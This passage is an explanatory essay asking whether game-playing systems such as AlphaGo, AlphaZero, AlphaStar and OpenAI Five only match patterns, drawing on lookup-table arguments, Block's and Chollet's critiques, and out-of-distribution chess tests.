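# Whether Game-Playing AI Systems Such as AlphaGo and AlphaStar Do More Than Match Patterns

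## The game-playing systems and the dispute about them

AlphaGo, AlphaZero, AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are computer programs that reached or passed the level of leading human players at Go, chess, StarCraft II and Dota 2 between 2016 and 2019. DeepMind, a London AI company that Google owns, built the first three, and OpenAI, in San Francisco, built OpenAI Five. All of them gained much of their skill by playing against copies or earlier versions of themselves, in far more games than a person could play in a lifetime. People have argued ever since about whether the programs choose moves by matching the current situation to patterns from practice, or whether they plan or even reason.

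IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, before AlphaGo and by a different method. It combined a search function, which simulated possible continuations, with an evaluation function, which gave each position a score. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces that design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. The design did not have the same success at Go. David Silver, the lead researcher on AlphaGo, told Communications of the ACM that human players have an intuition in Go that "appears far beyond the scope of brute force computation". Go's reputation for requiring intuition helps explain why a win at Go seemed to mean more than a win at chess.

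### What the three games ask of a player

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19 × 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a group that loses its last adjacent empty point comes off the board. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Both players see everything, which makes Go a game of perfect information, and the difficulty lies in the number of choices. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, against about 35 and 80 for chess. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible lines of play in Go and 10¹²³ in chess. Many lines lead to the same position, so there are fewer distinct positions, about 10¹⁷⁰ according to DeepMind's chief executive Demis Hassabis in *AI as the Ultimate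 Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026).

AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game, one against one. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), gathers resources, puts up buildings, produces units and tries to destroy everything the opponent has built. Both sides act continuously rather than in turns, so speed and accuracy with the mouse matter a lot. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. To learn more they must scout, which can give away their own plans. Oriol Vinyals, one of AlphaStar's developers, compared the game on the Lex Fridman Podcast to chess in which the other half of the board is invisible and the players build their own pieces. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) says there are up to 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, and that the program takes thousands of actions before it learns whether it has won. Units counter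 one another roughly as in rock-paper-scissors, so an army that easily beats one opponent may be useless against the next. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of AI researchers, describes the game's long-term strategy as including preparing and then hiding a surprise attack.

In Dota 2, two teams of five compete to destroy the main building in the enemy base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities. Much of the map is hidden here too, play is continuous, and a match often lasts more than half an hour. At any moment a player can move, attack, or use an ability or item, often with many possible targets, so there are thousands of options. Dota 2 also requires teamwork. Human teams coordinate mostly by voice, and each player has a slightly different role. *Thoughts on Esport AIs* (2018) describes OpenAI Five as five networks, one per hero, with no channel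 for messages between them. But each network received everything its teammates could see, much as if every professional had a split-screen view of the whole team.

### How the programs learn

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to bring the outputs closer to a target. AlphaGo used two main kinds of network, a policy network and a value network. The policy network takes a position *s* and gives a probability *p*(*a* | *s*) to each possible move *a*. The value network takes a position and returns one number, *v*(*s*), an estimate of who will win.

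The simplest way to train a policy network is imitation learning, which adjusts the network's weights to make the moves played in other players' games more probable. AlphaGo's training started this way, with 30 million positions from an online Go server. This method is limited because predicting what a good amateur or professional would do is a different goal from winning.

Reinforcement learning trains a program with a reward instead of examples. The program plays, and its weights change according to the result. In AlphaGo the result *z* was +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For every move in the game, training pushed the weights in the direction that raises log *p*(*a* | *s*), multiplied by *z*, so moves from won games became more likely and moves from lost games less likely. This is crude, since a lost game usually contains plenty of good moves, but over many games the good moves turn up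 more often on the winning side. The value network also learned from results, by reducing the squared difference between *z* and *v*(*s*).

A program learning a game through reinforcement learning needs an opponent, and in self-play it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. IBM researchers used self-play in 1992 for TD-Gammon, a backgammon program. AlphaGo's policy network later played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself, which kept it from adapting too closely to a single opponent.

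Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, says AlphaGo took hundreds of thousands of practice games. That looks too low, because Silver and colleagues trained the value network on 30 million self-play positions, each from a separate game. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* suggests a hundred million games, compared with perhaps 50,000 in the lifetime of Lee Sedol, the champion AlphaGo beat. Even 30 million is 600 times Lee's total, and the suspicion that the programs' skill comes from the sheer amount of practice begins with this gap.

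Unlike AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, the Go and chess programs also run a tree search, a procedure outside the network that tries out sequences of future moves before choosing a move.

Researchers usually report playing strength in Elo, a rating scale on which only the differences between players' ratings matter. A player who is *d* points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of about 76 percent, and a 230-point lead gives about 79 percent. Elo is calculated only from game results, so it does not measure how a player chooses moves.

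### The systems and their results

AlphaGo first beat Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, four games to one. In 2017 DeepMind introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games and defeated the strongest earlier versions of AlphaGo. In December of that year, AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) and beat the leading chess program, Stockfish.

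DeepMind did not release these programs, so much of the outside research on how such systems work uses open-source successors. One is KataGo, created by David Wu, which plays Go at a superhuman level. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes KataGo's training. Another is Leela Chess Zero, a volunteer project that started in 2018 and applies AlphaZero's approach to chess.

OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning Dota 2 world champions, in April 2019. In October 2019 DeepMind reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 percent of active players on StarCraft II's official server and had reached Grandmaster, the top league, with all three races. This is a weaker result than the others because the player base is very large, so many people could still be better than a player in the top 0.2 percent.

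### Who disagrees, and about what

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, is probably the best-known doubter, but he did not at first claim that the programs merely match patterns. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, called the Go programs "a deeply structured hybrid" of deep learning and tree search, and approved of the design. (The paper uses "AlphaStar" as a group name for AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, not for the later StarCraft program.) His complaint was about what DeepMind had built in and how narrow the result was. Engineers had supplied the search procedure, the rules and the layout of the board. Marcus argued that, without retraining, the programs could not switch to a smaller board or try to lose territory on purpose, as a person who knows Go can.

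Five years later, an amateur beat a top Go program in 14 of 15 games by exploiting a blind spot. Marcus then wrote in *David beats Go-liath* (2023) that he had always wondered whether AlphaGo "really and deeply understood Go" or was relying in part on massive data.

In *AlphaStar: Impressive for RL progress, not for AGI progress* (2019), a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer orthonormal concluded from AlphaStar's games that it executed a few solid plans extremely well but hardly adapted them to the opponent, because it had "no representation of causal thinking". But orthonormal also credited AlphaStar with learning useful concepts, such as staying out of a particular unit's range. The AI researcher François Chollet argues that, given unlimited practice data, developers can train a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task, so the skill alone is poor evidence of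 intelligence.

On the other side, Hassabis describes AlphaGo's most famous move against Lee as "a display of incredible foresight" and as proof that the system could go beyond mimicking human experts. Silver made a similar claim for AlphaZero, saying that it exhibits "the essence of creativity" (MIT Technology Review, *How AlphaZero has rewritten the rules of game play on its own*, 2019). In 2025, according to Physics World, he told an audience in Heidelberg that giving a system existing human knowledge leaves open the deepest question for AI, "how it can learn for itself to solve problems". Silver sees learning from one's own experience as the achievement, but a doubter can discount it because the system needed millions of games to learn.

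Marcus and Hassabis describe AlphaGo's mechanism in similar ways. In Hassabis and Manyika, Hassabis explains that AlphaGo learned a model of plausible moves and then considered only the most fruitful paths, which is close to Marcus's 2018 description. Hassabis also grants that finding a new strategy falls short of true invention, which he would want to see in a system that could devise a game as deep as Go. He and Marcus disagree mostly about how to characterize this mechanism and how well it would work beyond board games.

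The argument over AlphaStar is about how the system works internally. In the discussion below orthonormal's post, one commenter pointed out that a policy network like AlphaZero's plays Go at a professional level without search and handles positions that never came up in training. The commenter asked what separates that from reasoning, and suggested that causal reasoning might be one more type of computation that training can find. orthonormal thought that finding it would be impractical with existing designs.

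### Six claims behind "only pattern matching"

Strictly speaking, pattern matching means choosing a move from learned features of the current position, without working out what would follow. People use the phrase much more loosely, to make at least six different claims.

| Claim about the program | What it asserts | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| It is a lookup table | It holds a stored list that gives the answer for each input on the list and nothing for any other | Positions that could not be on any list |
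| It interpolates | It blends the answers to similar positions from practice | Positions out of distribution, that is, unlike anything it met or was likely to meet in training |
| It never looks ahead | Nothing in it computes future moves, either in a tree search or inside the network | The program's design and, for the network, its internal workings |
| It cannot reason about new strategies | It cannot work out what would happen if it acted differently in cases it has never experienced | Opponents whose plans were absent from training |
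| It understands nothing | It has no grasp of the ideas that explain why a move is good | Evidence of such concepts inside the network, and of consistent use of them |
| It is not general | Its skill stops at the game it practised | Unfamiliar tasks |

Each claim needs its own test because most of them can be true or false independently of the others. Deep Blue looked ahead by design but could only play chess. A network could handle new positions well without computing anything about the future. But some claims do rule out others. A pure lookup table, for example, cannot look ahead while it plays, although whoever filled it in may have done so. Doubters also dispute different claims. In 2018, Marcus accepted that the Go programs look ahead but denied that they are general, while orthonormal accepted that AlphaStar has concepts but denied that it reasons about strategy.

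Much of the dispute is about whether these programs differ qualitatively from a pattern matcher or from a human player. A qualitative difference is one in the kind of computation that produces a move, not only in how good the move is. Playing strength is a poor guide to it. Silver and colleagues ran AlphaGo on one machine and on a large cluster. The cluster version won 77 percent of the games between them, a lead of about 210 Elo points, although both versions ran the same kind of computation. Different kinds of computation can also perform about equally well. The same researchers estimated who was winning a position by having a strong policy network play the game out to the end many times, and also by a single pass through the value network. The single pass came close to the same accuracy with 15,000 times less computation, and it simulated no future moves.

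## Lookup tables, and why these systems are not tables

A lookup table is a stored list of answers. The claim that a game-playing program is a lookup table is the easiest of the six to check, because people have built lookup tables for games. The best-known ones cover endgames in chess and checkers, and openings in chess and small-board Go.

### Tables that exist

A chess endgame tablebase lists every position with only a few pieces left, along with the result under perfect play. Tablebases are complete for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. A game starts with 32 pieces, and while eight or more remain, a program has to find its moves some other way.

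Programmers build these tables by retrograde analysis, which works backwards from the end of the game. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) describes the process for checkers. The program first listed all positions with one piece, which are wins for whoever owns the piece. It then worked out all positions with two pieces, from which play leads either to a one-piece position, whose result the program already had, or to a repetition, which is a draw. It continued in this way up to ten pieces. The finished database records whether each of 39 trillion positions is a win, loss or draw, and takes up 237 gigabytes. Checkers has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, so the database covers roughly one in 13 million.

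The team searched forwards from the starting position to connect it to the database. They saved only the top of the resulting proof, about 10 million positions. When someone consulting the proof reaches the end of a saved line, a search program works out the rest in about two minutes. So even the solution of checkers is part table and part computation. The team estimated that a table of every position would need about 10¹⁸ bytes even with excellent compression, and that a search without any table would visit about 10²¹ positions on very optimistic assumptions. More generally, *Is Complexity Important for Philosophy of Mind?* (2021) points out that a program with enough memory can reduce its computing to a minimum.

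The checkers proof establishes that perfect play leads to a draw and shows how either side can secure one. But it may not show how to win if the opponent makes a losing mistake, because the researchers did not need those lines of play to prove the draw.

A chess opening book lists early positions with recommended replies, taken from strong players' games and from analysis. A program can play from the book until its opponent makes a move that isn't in it. People who memorize openings have the same problem. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen (2020) observe in *The Game Is Not over Yet* that a Go player can improve results against an AI by learning long sequences in advance, but that a single deviation leaves the player unsure what to do next.

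KataGo, the open-source Go program, has generated large opening books for the 9 × 9 board. They contain millions of positions, each with KataGo's estimate of the chance of winning. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026), a forum post about the latest version, reports that the data grew by about 70 percent and that some evaluations deep in the book changed from winning to losing. More analysis can overturn these evaluations because they are estimates, unlike the exact results in a correct endgame database. The book also covers only a tiny fraction of the game, since even a 9 × 9 board has about 10³⁸ legal positions.

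Some older Go programs were closer to lookup tables than AlphaGo. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe GNU Go, which picked moves with the help of a hand-written database of useful local patterns. But each pattern fits many different boards, so even GNU Go was more than a table in the strict sense.

### The counting argument

Each of the 361 points on a full-size Go board can be empty, black or white, so there are 3³⁶¹ arrangements, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷². Roughly 1.2 percent of them, about 2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰, are legal. The computer scientist John Tromp has worked on counting the legal positions exactly, and the ChessProgramming.org page *John Tromp* gives all 171 digits of the total.

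AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games, is a good one to compare with this number. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, report that it played 4.9 million games against itself in a three-day training run. At 150 to 200 moves per game, that makes between 0.7 and 1 billion positions. The network's training used 700,000 batches of 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion with repeats, so a billion is about right. The share of all legal positions that came up in practice was then

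10⁹ / (2.08 × 10¹⁷⁰) ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁶².

More generous assumptions hardly change this. Treating rotations, reflections and swapped colours as the same position raises the share by a factor of 16 at most. AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move, and each could add a new position, but the share stays below 10⁻¹⁵⁸ even if all of those count as practice. A longer run of 29 million games raises it by only another factor of six.

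A complete table would also be impossible to store. Go has at most 362 options per turn, including a pass, so one recommended move takes nine bits. One move for every legal position takes about 1.9 × 10¹⁷¹ bits. The checkers team stored 154 positions in each byte, and at that density a Go table would still need about 10¹⁶⁹ bits. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007) cites a limit from quantum gravity of about 10¹²⁰ bits on the information the universe could hold. It also gives a much cruder limit of 10¹⁸⁴ bits, which assumes one bit in every smallest meaningful volume of space. A Go table would fit within the cruder limit, but Shieber notes that storage so dense would collapse under its own gravity.

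AlphaZero's network is too small to hold a plain list of the moves from its own training games, let alone a list for all of chess. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the network has 27.6 million weights and trained on 44 million games of chess. At 80 moves per game, those games contain about 3.5 billion positions, or nearly 130 for every weight. If each weight takes up 32 bits, the network has about a quarter of a bit per position, but identifying one move among 35 takes about five bits.

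Compression could shrink the list, since good moves are fairly predictable. But a program that predicts the move from the board is computing it, and what remains in memory is no longer a table.

The quarter of a bit is an average, so the network could still have memorized some positions. All 4.9 million of AlphaGo Zero's games began with the empty board, and the positions after the most popular replies must have come up very often. A network could easily have a fixed response to each of these, so AlphaGo Zero may play its first few moves from memory.

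The claim that these systems are literally lookup tables is even less plausible for StarCraft II and Dota 2. AlphaStar has 10²⁶ possible actions per step, so there are up to 10⁵² ways to play two steps, not counting the opponent's actions.

### Positions that arise in sensible play

These numbers count every legal Go position, but competent players would never reach most of them, so a table could leave those out. The relevant measure is how often a new game between competent players repeats positions from earlier games.

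Ruoss and colleagues measured how many of the boards in new chess games had already appeared in a large collection of earlier games. They extracted about 530 million different boards from 10 million games that people played on the website Lichess in February 2023. They then checked about 62,000 boards from 1,000 games played the following month. Only 14.7 percent were among the 530 million, and most of those came from very early in the game. A table of the 530 million boards would therefore have had no entry for about 85 percent of the boards in the new games. In a separate set of 10,000 chess puzzles, which start from harder positions, the overlap was 1.33 percent. The overlap would probably be larger for games between two copies of the same program, because they repeat openings more than a random crowd of people does.

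Players have more choices in Go, so games should diverge at least as quickly. If each position had only three sensible moves, there would be 3¹⁴ possible lines after 14 moves, or about 4.8 million, roughly the number of games in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. Games that follow popular openings will stay identical for longer, and different orders of moves can lead to the same board. But every further move triples the number of lines, and each of AlphaGo's games against Lee Sedol lasted more than 170 moves.

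A table could save space by listing only one reply to each opposing move, as the checkers proof did, because a player needs only one. In a 150-move game the opponent moves 75 times, and with three sensible choices each time the table still needs about 3⁷⁵ lines, or 6 × 10³⁵. With only two choices it needs about 4 × 10²². Different lines can reach the same position, which would reduce both figures, but even the smaller would have to fall by a factor of more than ten trillion to match a billion practised positions. The table would also fail as soon as the opponent played a move that its makers had left out as silly, much as the checkers proof may have no winning line after a blunder.

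AlphaGo, AlphaZero and similar systems are not literally lookup tables. They spend most of every serious game in positions that did not appear in their training, and they win those games. This does not explain how they win, since a network might, for instance, be interpolating between similar positions from its training.

### Block's argument that behaviour is not enough

Philosophers have used lookup tables to ask what anyone can learn about a mind from its behaviour. The best-known argument is Ned Block's, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Its target is the idea that a machine is intelligent if it has the capacity to give sensible replies to anything people say to it. This idea comes out of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. In outline, the argument runs:

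1. A large enough table could reproduce any behaviour that lasts for a limited time.
2. Such a table would not be intelligent.
3. So behaviour alone does not settle whether something is intelligent.

For the first premise, Block imagines a test that lasts an hour. There are only finitely many strings of sentences that anyone could type in that time. A very large team keeps the strings in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by asking what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores these strings on tape. When the judge types sentence A, the machine finds the strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B. When the judge types C, the machine looks for strings that begin with A, B and C, and so on. Block extends the idea to robots. Senses with limited resolution can receive only finitely many inputs in a given time, so programmers could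 in principle list those too.

The second premise rests on what happens inside the machine. Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever pun it prints earlier. He compares it to Jones, who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones appears to play brilliantly, but the grandmasters came up with the moves.

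Block says that if engineers built a machine with general means of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and had no human games to copy. Nobody thought of its moves in advance, so Block's verdict that a lookup table only repeats its makers' thinking does not automatically apply to it.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, disputes the second premise, arguing that the machine's lack of intelligence has to do with its linguistic behaviour and not its internal processes. But the first premise is enough for the dispute about game-playing programs. A table that listed the move AlphaGo would choose in every possible position would have beaten Lee Sedol with the same moves. However one defines intelligence, nobody could have told from the game records whether the moves were computed or read off a list.

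### What the impossible size changes

Block anticipated the objection that no such table could exist, and roughly estimated how large one for conversation would be. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and an hour's test uses 100 of them, the machine needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answered that the size does not matter, because the target was a claim about what the word "intelligence" means, and a counterexample to such a claim only has to be conceivable.

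One could amend the definition so that intelligence is the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of resources. Block had two main answers. First, the amendment gives up the original position, since it adds a condition on how the machine works inside. Second, it is ambiguous. If a machine only has to postpone the explosion for long enough, some version of the table might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, humans might not qualify, since they too may manage only because the problems they face are short. The second answer seems weaker, because a table that postponed the explosion through an hour's conversation would need much cleverer compression than Block describes.

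Shieber accepts that Block's machine is logically possible but argues that a test can still rule it out in practice, because the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber rounds the crude limit on the universe's storage up to 10²⁰⁰ bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that number gives a maximum conversation length of about 670 bits. English carries about one bit per character, so this is about 670 characters, or less than a minute of speech. Even if the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the test would need only about 800 words. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) also accounts for the time that signals take to cross the machine, which lowers the limit to about 27 seconds.

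Shieber also addresses the fact that a judge can try only a sample of conversations. If a machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance that it would succeed in more than 75 out of 100 random ones would be below one in 500, and that chance falls exponentially as the sample grows. This result depends on the judge choosing questions that the machine's makers could not foresee.

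The same reasoning works for Go, with a much smaller table. A network the size of AlphaZero's takes up about 10⁹ bits. If the opponent has three sensible moves each turn, there are more than 10⁹ lines of play after 19 opposing moves. If the opponent may play any of 250 legal moves, four moves are enough. A table of that size could not hold a reply to every line such an opponent might play over a whole game.

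In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes critics who grant that a giant lookup table understands nothing but say that a compact program with the same conversation would be different. They argue that to explain how the program could be so compact, we would have to suppose that it contains abstract concepts and the ability to learn and reason. Aaronson finds this argument extremely interesting but is reluctant to endorse it as an account of sentience, since it would make a program sentient because of its efficiency. He concludes only that anyone who says a computer could never pass the Turing test has to say something about the memory or time it would need, because a finite table could pass in principle.

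A compact Go program must exploit regularities in the game because it has no room to store an answer for every position, but its size doesn't show which regularities it uses. They could be shallow, such as which shapes usually go with a win, or they could include the consequences of particular moves. Either kind could fit into a few million weights. Quite different designs can also produce similar judgements. Ruoss and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the judgements of Stockfish, a chess program that searches ahead, and the best of these networks played at grandmaster level without running a search procedure.

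Winning games can therefore rule out a table, but it cannot by itself show how a program produces its moves. That takes evidence from inside the program, or from positions unlike those it practised on, where different methods should give different results. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on unfamiliar positions. As the positions became less familiar, the models broke the rules of chess more often. Tests on familiar positions alone would have overstated their competence.

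## Pattern recognition that extends to new positions

A network that only interpolated could play well in new positions by blending the answers to similar ones from its training, without storing a list of positions. The claim that game-playing programs work this way is more serious than the claim that they use lookup tables, because it fits their success in new positions. Whether it is true depends largely on what counts as similar, and Go programs have measured similarity in very different ways.

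### From pattern lists to deep networks

GNU Go, the older program with a hand-written database, uses small diagrams of part of the board. GNU Go's *The Pattern Code* explains that each diagram marks which points must hold a friendly stone, hold an enemy stone or be empty, and which can be anything. The program looks for each diagram in all eight rotations and reflections, and a match suggests a move. Many patterns also have a condition. For example, one pattern for connecting stones applies only if the program could capture something after playing the suggested move and letting the opponent reply at a particular point. GNU Go therefore looks ahead a little in small areas, but not over the full board.

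Whenever the developers found a tactical mistake, they added a pattern to correct it. Egri-Nagy and Törmänen describe how the patterns eventually began to interact in unpredictable ways, and the program became weaker.

AlphaGo also contained a simple pattern matcher, which it used to play out games quickly during its search. Silver and colleagues call this the rollout policy. For each possible move, it checked the 3 × 3 square around the move and a diamond of 12 points around the opponent's last move. It noted the colour of each stone and whether the stone's group had one, two, or at least three adjacent empty points. Every pattern had a weight, which came from training on 8 million positions from human games. The program added up the weights of the patterns that a move matched, along with a few hand-written features, and turned the totals into probabilities:

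*p*(*a* | *s*) = exp(*w* · *f*(*s*, *a*)) / Σ_b exp(*w* · *f*(*s*, *b*))

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) records which patterns move *a* matches in position *s*, *w* holds the weights, and the sum runs over all legal moves *b*. This method predicted the human expert's move 24.2 percent of the time.

AlphaGo's policy network predicted 57.0 percent of expert moves in positions kept out of its training. The best earlier result from other groups was 44.4 percent. The 57.0 percent came from a large network that averaged its predictions over all eight orientations of the board, and the smaller network that AlphaGo used in matches reached 55.4 percent. Small improvements in prediction made AlphaGo much stronger.

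Nearly all of the network's advantage came from how it processed the board. Engineers also gave it some ready-made facts about each position, including whether a ladder (a long forced chase across the board) would succeed. Without those facts, using only the stones and the recent moves, it still predicted 55.7 percent of moves.

The policy network had 13 layers. In the version for matches, the first layer moved 192 filters over the board, each a 5 × 5 grid of weights. At every point, a filter multiplied the inputs by its weights, added up the results, and gave zero if the sum was negative. This resembles checking a list of patterns, except that a match can be partial. The next 11 layers applied 3 × 3 filters to the outputs of the layer before, so they found patterns among patterns. In symbols, each of these layers computed

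*h*ₖ₊₁ = max(0, *W*ₖ ∗ *h*ₖ + *b*ₖ),

where *h*ₖ is the previous layer's output, *W*ₖ and *b*ₖ are learned weights, and ∗ means sliding the filters over the board.

Stacking the layers widens the area of the board that can affect how the network rates a move. The first layer reaches two lines in each direction and the next 11 add one line each, so the rating can depend on stones 13 lines away, compared with one line for the 3 × 3 patterns. Stacking also lets features affect one another. In the rollout policy, a pattern adds the same amount to a move's total regardless of the rest of the board, but in a deep network, a shape can count in favour of a move beside a strong group and against it beside a weak one.

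Nobody could get the same effect by listing larger patterns, because there are too many. Each point near the move is either empty or holds a stone of either colour whose group has one, two, or more adjacent empty points, which makes seven possible states. The points around the move can therefore be arranged in up to 7⁸ (about 5.8 million) ways in a 3 × 3 square and up to 7²⁴ (about 2 × 10²⁰) ways in a 5 × 5 square. The network works without such a list because its large patterns share smaller parts.

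In DeepMind's tournament, AlphaGo's policy network, playing without tree search, was rated 1,517 Elo, and GNU Go was rated 431. A lead of that size means an expected score of about 99.8 percent against GNU Go. The network was also rated higher than Pachi, a program that ran 400,000 simulations per move and was rated 1,298.

### The dense-sampling argument

François Chollet has made the best-known case that results like these show little about intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he imagines a table that matches each new input to the most similar stored one and returns the action listed for it. The table can handle only inputs close to those it stores, but Chollet argues that it could still solve any task with unlimited training data, "such as any video game". Developers would only have to sample the possible situations densely and list a suitable action for each.

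The argument has four steps:

1. Self-play provides practically unlimited data.
2. The training positions therefore cover the game so densely that every position in a match is close to some of them.
3. A system that can handle only close cases can then win.
4. So a win is not evidence that the system can do anything more.

A commenter in a forum discussion of AlphaStar quoted a blunter version from Chollet, who said researchers learn nothing from whether a program beats top players at StarCraft or Dota. If it wins, its developers trained it on enough data, and if it loses, they should train it on ten times more games. The blog post *Link* summarizes his earlier essay, from July 2017, which describes deep networks as smooth transformations of their inputs. Training examples alone determine the transformation, so the network needs a dense sample of the cases it will have to handle.

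AlphaGo's value network generalized better when its training positions came from separate games. Silver and colleagues first trained it on complete human games. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone but have the same final result, and the network memorized the results. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training positions and 0.37 on new ones. The team then trained it on 30 million self-play positions, each from a different game, and the errors became 0.226 and 0.234. This supports Chollet's view that developers can produce skill by supplying more data, but with nearly equal errors on both sets, the network was also no longer relying on having seen a position before.

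The argument's weak point is its second step, which does not specify what "close" means. If it means having nearly the same stones on the board, most legal Go positions are not close to any that AlphaGo Zero practised on, because it practised on a tiny share of them. A single stone can also decide whether a large group lives or dies, so a program that copied the answer from the most similar-looking board would often be badly wrong.

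In chess, too, nearly identical positions can call for different plans. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, gives an example from a network that plays without search. In one position, the network advances a pawn to trap White's rook, which cannot retreat because a white pawn stands behind it. When the team removed that white pawn, the network no longer chose this plan, though only one of the 64 squares had changed. The team presumably picked an example that makes the network look good, but it shows that the network does not simply compare boards square by square.

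Chollet's table could measure similarity in a better way, and he acknowledges that how far it generalizes depends on "the abstraction capabilities of the hash function", the rule that matches new inputs to stored ones. But learning to play well mostly consists of finding a rule that groups positions by what a player should do in them. If a network has found such a rule, calling it an interpolator may be accurate but omits the main thing it learned.

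Still, a win alone does not show how far a system's skill extends beyond its training. Chollet allows that deep learning may turn out to generalize more strongly, but says researchers would have to show this by measuring it directly.

### Chess without search

Networks that play without tree search are useful for this question because no separate search procedure can correct their mistakes. Ruoss and colleagues trained several networks to imitate Stockfish. The largest has 270 million weights and learned from 15.3 billion estimates of a player's chance of winning after a particular legal move. To choose a move, the network estimated this chance for every legal move and played the one with the highest estimate, without trying out any replies.

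The network achieved a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 against people in blitz (fast chess) on Lichess. It also fully solved 95.4 percent of 10,000 puzzles. Memorization cannot explain these results, because about 85 percent of the positions in the test games and nearly all the puzzle positions were new to the network.

A network can play this well without learning from Stockfish. Leela Chess Zero's value network, which learned through self-play, scored higher than the Ruoss network when both played without search, by 2418 to 2299 in the same tournament. Deeper networks generally did better. Among smaller networks with the same number of weights, one with two layers solved 54.7 percent of a set of puzzles and one with 16 layers solved 81.3 percent, though four layers did worse than two and more than 16 brought no benefit. The advantage of deeper networks fits the idea that they build up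 their answers in stages. Those stages might include looking ahead, which researchers have since found signs of inside a chess network.

The rating of 2895 needs some qualification:

- The network saw only the current board, so it could not tell when it was about to draw by repeating a position for the third time. The team added a check for moves that would immediately cause such a draw.
- In overwhelmingly won positions, many moves had almost the same estimated chance of winning. The network sometimes switched between winning plans without finishing any of them. When its five best moves all scored above 99 percent, the team asked Stockfish to confirm this and then played Stockfish's favourite among them.
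- A strong human player who looked at the games found occasional tactical mistakes.

So some of the network's strength in won positions came from Stockfish. Against other programs on Lichess, the network's rating was only 2299. The team suggests that programs may exploit tactical mistakes more effectively and, unlike people, do not resign lost games, but also that ratings from the two groups of opponents may not be comparable. The network was still much weaker than Stockfish, which was rated 2711 in the team's tournament with the same short thinking time it had used to produce the training data. At that rating difference, the network would be expected to score about 9 percent against Stockfish.

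Ruoss and colleagues conclude that large networks can approximate general algorithms and are more than "mere" pattern recognizers. Their results don't fully support this, because the test games came from the same website as the training games and were played only a month later. The boards were mostly new but of the same kinds as those in training, so a very good interpolator could have done as well.

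### Boards unlike any in training

A harder test uses kinds of positions that are absent from the training data. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network of the same size on the data from Ruoss and colleagues, with two changes. First, they removed every board that can arise only after a pawn reaches the far side and turns into another piece, such as boards with three white queens or with two bishops of one player on squares of the same colour. These boards made up less than half a percent of the data. Second, they trained the network only to predict Stockfish's best move and did not restrict it to legal moves, so it had to learn the rules from examples.

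The researchers then tested the network on the kinds of boards they had removed, and on others much further from ordinary chess. In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order. The most extreme boards gave White up to 15 knights and four rooks. The table shows how often the network's move was legal, how often it was Stockfish's first choice, and how often it was among Stockfish's top ten.

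| Boards | Legal (%) | First choice (%) | Top ten (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar puzzles | 100 | 70.5 | 96.9 |
| Familiar game positions | 100 | 56.3 | 94.2 |
| Out-of-distribution puzzles | 99.6 | 67.7 | 92.9 |
| Game positions with extra pieces | 97.2 | 30.5 | 43.1 |
| Game positions with same-coloured bishops | 97.6 | 30.6 | 50.5 |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5 | 22.7 | 88.8 |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2 | 2.0 | 13.8 |

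The network applied the rules very well to new boards. On the out-of-distribution puzzles, it made four illegal moves in 1,000. Each time, it moved a piece that was shielding its own king from attack, a mistake human beginners also make. Even on the boards crowded with knights and rooks, nine moves in ten were legal. A system that copied moves from similar-looking boards should have broken the rules far more often, so the network had apparently learned how each piece moves independently of the arrangements it had seen.

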